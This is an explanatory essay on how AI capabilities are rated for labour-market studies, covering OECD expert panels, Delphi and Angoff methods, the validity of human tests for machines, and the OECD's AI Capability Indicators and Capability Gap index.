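Errors can also arise as scores pass from one study to the next. *AI Exposure Scores* maps some of the research that relies on the 2023 scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. For the scores, one of these studies cites only two later papers that used them, not *GPTs are GPTs* itself. Its readers are two citations away from the original researchers' warnings about what the scores can't show.

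### Do tests for people measure the same thing in machines?

Staneva gives the case for rating AI on tests written for people, as the OECD did. The tests are standardised and repeatable, and they allow a comparison with human performance.

Experts who advised the OECD had two objections to assessing machines with tests designed for people. Such tests may leave out things that matter for machines. They also assume that success reflects a general ability that will help with other problems. This is usually a safe inference when an adult answers difficult numeracy questions, but a machine's success on one task may not imply any such ability.

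Suppose an adult and a machine each take a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions:

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Machine | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The adult and the machine have the same score, but the adult has about a 90 per cent chance of answering a new easy question correctly, and the machine has about a 60 per cent chance. Anyone who assumed from the score that the machine was as able as the adult would expect too much of it on easy questions and too little on difficult ones.

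*Using profiles of cognitive capability* adds that nearly all adult job applicants have abilities such as perceiving objects and following a conversation, so a test for people need not check for them. A machine that lacks one of them may still do well on the test, then fail in a job that depends on that ability.

Scores can also be too high because the questions are familiar. Messick notes that this happens on a reading test when someone already knows the passage. Language models have the same advantage when their training data include the test. A model may pass a test of whether it understands what other people believe because it has seen many similar stories, then fail when the story is unfamiliar.

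Some researchers have built tests meant to be valid for both people and machines, but this takes expert work on every item. The capability-profile researchers tried to reduce that work by labelling existing benchmark items with their mental demands, so that people and machines could in principle have profiles on the same scale. To check the method, they simulated 20 AI systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the simulated answers. The recovered values had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true ones.

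That is a good result, but the simulation and the analysis used the same assumptions about how abilities combine to produce an answer, so the check can't show whether real AI systems work that way. The researchers also concede that a machine may meet a demand differently from humans. For example, human programmers rely on planning and remembered procedures, while an AI system may succeed by matching patterns in code it has seen.

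The way an AI system reaches its answers matters more for some conclusions than for others. If researchers only want to know whether it can answer questions like those on a test, they can try it on new questions of the same kind, and its method doesn't matter. To conclude that it can do whatever an adult with the same score can do, they need evidence that abilities found together in people are also found together in AI systems. They could look for this evidence by giving many people and many AI systems the same unpublished questions and checking whether success on one kind of question predicts success on another in both groups.

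Even if the OECD's experts had rated every numeracy question correctly, they would have shown only which questions AI could answer. The broader conclusion, that AI could replace the numeracy of workers at a given level, is much harder to defend because comparisons so far show only a partial match between what humans and machines find difficult. It would need evidence from the work itself.

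## Which procedures improve the judgements, and when is a direct test better?

Researchers who have to rely on experts' ratings can still choose how to collect them. They can average the answers of people who never meet, bring everybody together until they agree, or combine the two. Baret and colleagues describe six methods:

| Method | What the experts do | The group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Answer a questionnaire alone | Average |
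| Classical method | Answer test questions with known answers, then the real questions | Average weighted by test results |
| Delphi | Answer alone and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, then answer again, for two or more rounds | Average of the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Answer test questions and real ones alone, discuss them with a facilitator, then answer the real ones again alone | Weighted average of the second answers |
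| Nominal group technique | Answer alone, discuss face to face, then answer again anonymously | Average of the second answers |
| Facilitated discussion, such as the Sheffield method | Discuss the question under a facilitator | Whatever the group agrees on |

Averaging suits long questionnaires and large groups, but it gives a language specialist as much say as a roboticist on a question about welding. In a discussion, people can defer to whoever knows most. They may also give in to groupthink or to a dominant colleague, so a discussion needs a facilitator who involves everyone and keeps their own views out of it. The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous, which is meant to let experts learn from one another without that pressure.

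The classical method and IDEA give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Suppose three experts see a 20, 60 and 90 per cent chance that AI can weld a certain joint. The plain average is 57 per cent. If the third expert did best on the test questions, the weights might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the result would be

0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 = 74 per cent

Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that testing experts may alienate them. When the ratings are of AI, an expert may also do well on the test questions by remembering published results, which doesn't help them rate tasks that nobody has tested. It also takes many questions to tell experts apart. The OECD has test results for 16 of the science questions its experts rated. If one expert got 13 of those right and another got 11, the difference could easily be luck.

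### The second round that nobody filled in

For its 2016 pilot, the OECD brought experts together for two days to work through 113 questions. This was expensive and left them little time to think alone. From 2021 the OECD used a modified Delphi method for most of its studies. Experts first rated the questions online. They then discussed their ratings openly, unlike in a standard Delphi, because sometimes only one or two of them knew of a system that could do a task.

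The OECD invited the experts to revise their ratings after the meeting, but none did, so it dropped the second round from later studies. According to Baret and colleagues, the experts often said in the meeting how they would change a rating, and they may have felt that this was enough. They had also spent a long time on the first survey. The OECD's figures therefore reflect the experts' views before the discussion, and the evidence that they later agreed comes from the project team's account of it.

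It is hard to know how much the experts agreed. An expert who rates AI at 20 per cent and one who rates it at 70 per cent can both accept that AI has trouble with questions that combine text and pictures. A second set of ratings would have shown whether the experts had changed their minds or had only found a description they could all accept.

The ILO also held several rounds of Delphi-style discussion for its 2025 exposure index and used the results to develop an AI assistant that predicts scores for tasks. A mistake that the discussion didn't correct could therefore affect the scores of tasks that no expert had considered.

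The OECD might have obtained revised ratings by asking for them during the meeting, right after the group discussed each disputed question. Some exam boards do this when they set a pass mark.

### What exam boards have learned

Exam boards often set pass marks by the Angoff method, which dates from 1971. Judges who know the subject imagine a borderline candidate, someone who is only just good enough to pass. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that judges who find this difficult picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would answer a question correctly. The exam board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. If the averages for a three-question test are 80, 60 and 40 per cent, the pass mark is

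0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 out of 3

Like people who rate AI, Angoff judges predict how a test-taker they can't observe will do on a particular question. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* notes that judges can have very different ideas of a borderline candidate, much as the OECD's raters had different AI systems in mind. But real candidates then take the exam, so researchers can check the judges' estimates.

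In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008), seven judges estimated the difficulty of two tests on anatomy and physiology for fitness teachers. They made their first estimates at home and could revise them in a meeting. There they discussed the questions on both tests, and for the second test they also saw the percentage of all candidates who had answered each question correctly.

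| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and results |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real difficulty, before the meeting | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with real difficulty, after the meeting | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Average number of estimates each judge changed | 5 of 27 | 11 of 28 |
| Pass mark implied by the estimates, before and after | 21, 21 | 20, 19 |
| Average mark of real borderline candidates | 17.9 | 17.6 |

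Discussion alone made almost no difference to accuracy. Seeing the results helped the judges put the questions in the right order, but it barely corrected their tendency to expect too much of borderline candidates.

The study is small, and correlations based on fewer than 30 questions are imprecise. The judges were also more accurate on the second test before they saw any results, so the two tests may not have been equally easy to judge. More importantly, the results they saw came from the same 117 students whose performance they had to predict. Forty-six of those students counted as borderline, so a judge who copied the results would have done well.

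Some judges seem to rely on whatever figures they receive. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009), judges for a medical licensing exam received accurate results for some questions and altered results for others, and they changed their estimates substantially in both cases. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014), a study of 18 panels, reports that judges generally differed less after seeing results, and that every panel's pass mark changed significantly. But if judges adopt wrong figures as readily as right ones, their closer agreement isn't evidence that they judge better.

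Researchers disagree about how well the Angoff method works without test results. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a study of a British exam for doctors, cites research in which unaided judgements of difficulty were close to random. It also found that a pass mark set by statistical equating, which uses past results to hold the standard constant, had higher predictive validity than one based partly on the Angoff method. *Insights into the Angoff method* is more favourable and recommends about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more questions. However, it simulated the judges on a computer, so its conclusions depend on how closely its assumptions match real judges. Like Novaković, it concludes that a second round is redundant unless the judges receive new data.

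There is less evidence about training. Inexperienced judges tend to give estimates close to the average. Training might correct this, but none of these studies isolates its effect. For example, Novaković's panel included two newcomers and five people who had used the method before, and all seven attended the same meetings.

The Angoff studies suggest that showing experts relevant test results will improve their ratings of AI more than discussion alone. The results will rarely cover the exact task, so experts need to judge how far they apply. A researcher can check whether they are doing this by asking each expert why their rating matches the published score or differs from it. Clauser and colleagues' method would also work. The researcher gives raters false scores for a few tasks, sees whether anyone objects, and tells them the truth afterwards.

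### Rewriting a vague question

Researchers can also improve the question itself. "Can AI prepare an expense report?" leaves open the system, the preparation, the scope, the standard of success and the date. This version settles all five:

> On 1 December 2026, an accounts office gives model M its travel policy and ten old claims with the correct totals. Model M can read scanned documents and use a calculator. A clerk may spend one day writing instructions for it, but nobody trains it further. It then prepares expense reports for 200 claims chosen at random from all those the office received in November 2026, including those that are handwritten or missing receipts. A report is correct if it states the amount owed correctly to the cent and flags every missing or duplicate receipt. Nobody corrects the reports. How likely is it that at least 190 of the 200 reports are correct?

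A real question would give the model's name and version.

There is some evidence that wording the scope and the standard of success more precisely helps, though it comes from other kinds of rating. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified vague rules for classifying political texts, people agreed more. A language model's scores became less stable when Ledingham and colleagues removed the numbers that marked the bands of their scale. The OECD's clearer instructions of 2022 are weaker evidence, because it changed several things at once.

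Telling raters which system to judge, how much preparation to allow and what date to assume should help, but nobody appears to have tested each change separately. The OECD's experts pictured different robots when they rated job tasks, so naming one should bring their ratings closer together. Confusion over dates explains much of the disagreement between the four numeracy specialists, so it makes sense to give a date, though raters may not keep to it. Saying how much preparation to allow may not be enough either, since one of those specialists ignored the year of preparation that the instructions allowed.

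Precise wording can also create a new problem. Suppose three raters agree that the model will get nearly all claims right but differ slightly about its accuracy. If mistakes on different claims are independent, their answers should be:

| Model's accuracy on each claim | Chance of at least 190 correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 93% | 17% |
| 95% | 58% |
| 97% | 96% |

The raters' estimates of the model's accuracy differ by only four points, but their answers differ by 79. The researcher should therefore also ask each rater how many of the 200 reports they expect to be correct. The three would say 186, 190 and 194, so the researcher would see that they nearly agree about the model.

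The rewritten question also describes a test. The office already has the claims, and if checking each report takes five minutes, a clerk can check all 200 in about 17 hours. Paying twelve experts €800 each, the fee the OECD offered some of its science raters, would cost €9,600 and produce only opinions. A direct test is better when the system exists, somebody can collect typical cases and recognise a correct result, and mistakes made during the test do no harm.

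### Why the OECD turned to tests

The OECD reached a similar conclusion after its 2021 and 2022 studies. It had planned to repeat its expert ratings every two to five years, but even a small panel took more time and money than expected. Baret and colleagues also report that the experts' numerical ratings still didn't agree well enough after several attempts to improve the instructions. Meanwhile, computer scientists were publishing more and more of the test results the experts already relied on, so it made sense to use those results directly.

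But a minister can't tell from a list of scores on narrow benchmarks what AI can do in a school or an office. The OECD therefore changed experts' job from predicting whether AI could answer a question to finding the relevant tests and explaining what the results meant.

Experts are especially useful when a system fails a test, because it might pass with a different set-up. If model M gets 150 of the 200 expense reports right, an expert can examine the 50 mistakes and judge whether a better scanning tool would fix them or whether the model misapplies the travel policy. The office can then make the change and rerun the test.

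### The OECD's scales of AI capability

The main product of this approach, the AI Capability Indicators of 2025, consists of nine scales: language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, critical thinking (including metacognition), memory and learning, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, to every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD placed AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales.

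According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The rating describes the state of the art in general, and a particular system may lack some of the abilities at that level, so an employer can't tell from the rating what any one product can do.

The scales depend on experts' judgement in several ways. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped to develop them, which meant deciding what the levels should be and which abilities belong at each. Choosing which scales to include also required judgement; the OECD's technical report includes a draft scale for consciousness that the OECD left out of the 2025 release. Experts also decide how far a test result supports a given level. A further 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024.

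The ratings rely most on judgement at the top of the scales. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but the higher ones include abilities that nobody has tested properly, for which the experts supplied estimates. If two abilities are both rated 3, a reader can't tell from the ratings whether the evidence for them is equally good. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so equal ratings may not mean that AI is equally close to people in both abilities.

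### The gap between AI and jobs

In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to compare AI's abilities with the requirements of occupations. Its AI Capability Gap index is low when AI is close to having the abilities a job requires, which suggests the job is more exposed to AI. The OECD presents the index as a guide to how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years. But the index measures only the current gap, so any forecast also needs a judgement about how fast AI will progress.

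The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (2025) sets out a plan for this kind of comparison. People who know the jobs would first judge the level of each ability needed for a sample of occupations and tasks. AI-based techniques and statistics would then extend those judgements to the rest of O\*NET, and the OECD could calculate the gaps.

One of its examples is a teacher who adapts lessons to the needs of different pupils. The OECD tentatively puts this task at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. Suppose AI were at level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two. A simple way to measure the gap is to add up the shortfalls:

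(5 − 3) + (5 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 7

The result depends on judgements about both AI and the work. If somebody judged that the task needed only level 4 language, the gap would fall to 6. A mistake about the work affects only that task or job, but a mistake about AI's level affects every job that requires more than that level.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the index for several groups among the roughly 900 occupations:

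| Occupational group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. The low figures for production and food preparation are more surprising, since scores based on language models usually show little exposure for manual work. One reason is that the OECD's scales also cover robots. Another may be that these jobs require fairly low levels of most abilities, so even if AI can't do the work at all because it lacks the dexterity, the missing dexterity adds only a point or two to the total. A small gap can therefore mean that AI is nearly able to do a job, or that it lacks one ability the job can't be done without.

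The results are also sensitive to how AI's abilities are rated. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, high exposure would extend to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Rating those abilities one level too low would therefore understate the exposure of the same jobs. The 2025 ratings also leave out anything AI has learned to do since November 2024.

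### When to keep asking people

Some abilities, such as social interaction and creativity, still have no good test, and physical work is also hard to test. To test whether a robot can move a paralysed patient from a bed to a wheelchair, somebody has to obtain the robot, adapt it and find a safe substitute for the patient, whereas a panel can give an opinion within weeks.

However, experts' judgements are hardest to check in these areas. The OECD's numeracy raters knew of few relevant test results, and the experts judging nursing or hairdressing had even less evidence. A rating of an untested task may be the best evidence available and still be poor, so a government that acts on it should be ready to change its policy when test results arrive.

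Ratings can also give earlier warning than benchmarks, which usually appear only once researchers have begun to work on a problem and may take years to build. In 2025 the OECD announced plans for a panel of experts who, from 2026, would answer monthly questions about abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. It hoped to learn early when researchers were turning to problems that had been too hard for AI. It also planned to identify where new tests were needed and to begin developing some in 2027.

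Such a panel may give its warning late, since forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how fast language models would improve. It may also struggle to recruit the people who know most about unreleased systems, who often work for the companies that build them. Baret and colleagues report that computer scientists in industry were reluctant to take part because of business secrecy.

Averaging the answers or using a majority vote could also hide an early warning that AI can do a task. Suppose one member of a panel of twelve knows of a laboratory robot that can put rods in a customer's hair, and the other eleven have never heard of it. The majority would say that AI can't do the task, although one working system is enough to show that it can. A survey meant to give early warning should therefore ask anyone who says yes to name the system, so that somebody can test it.
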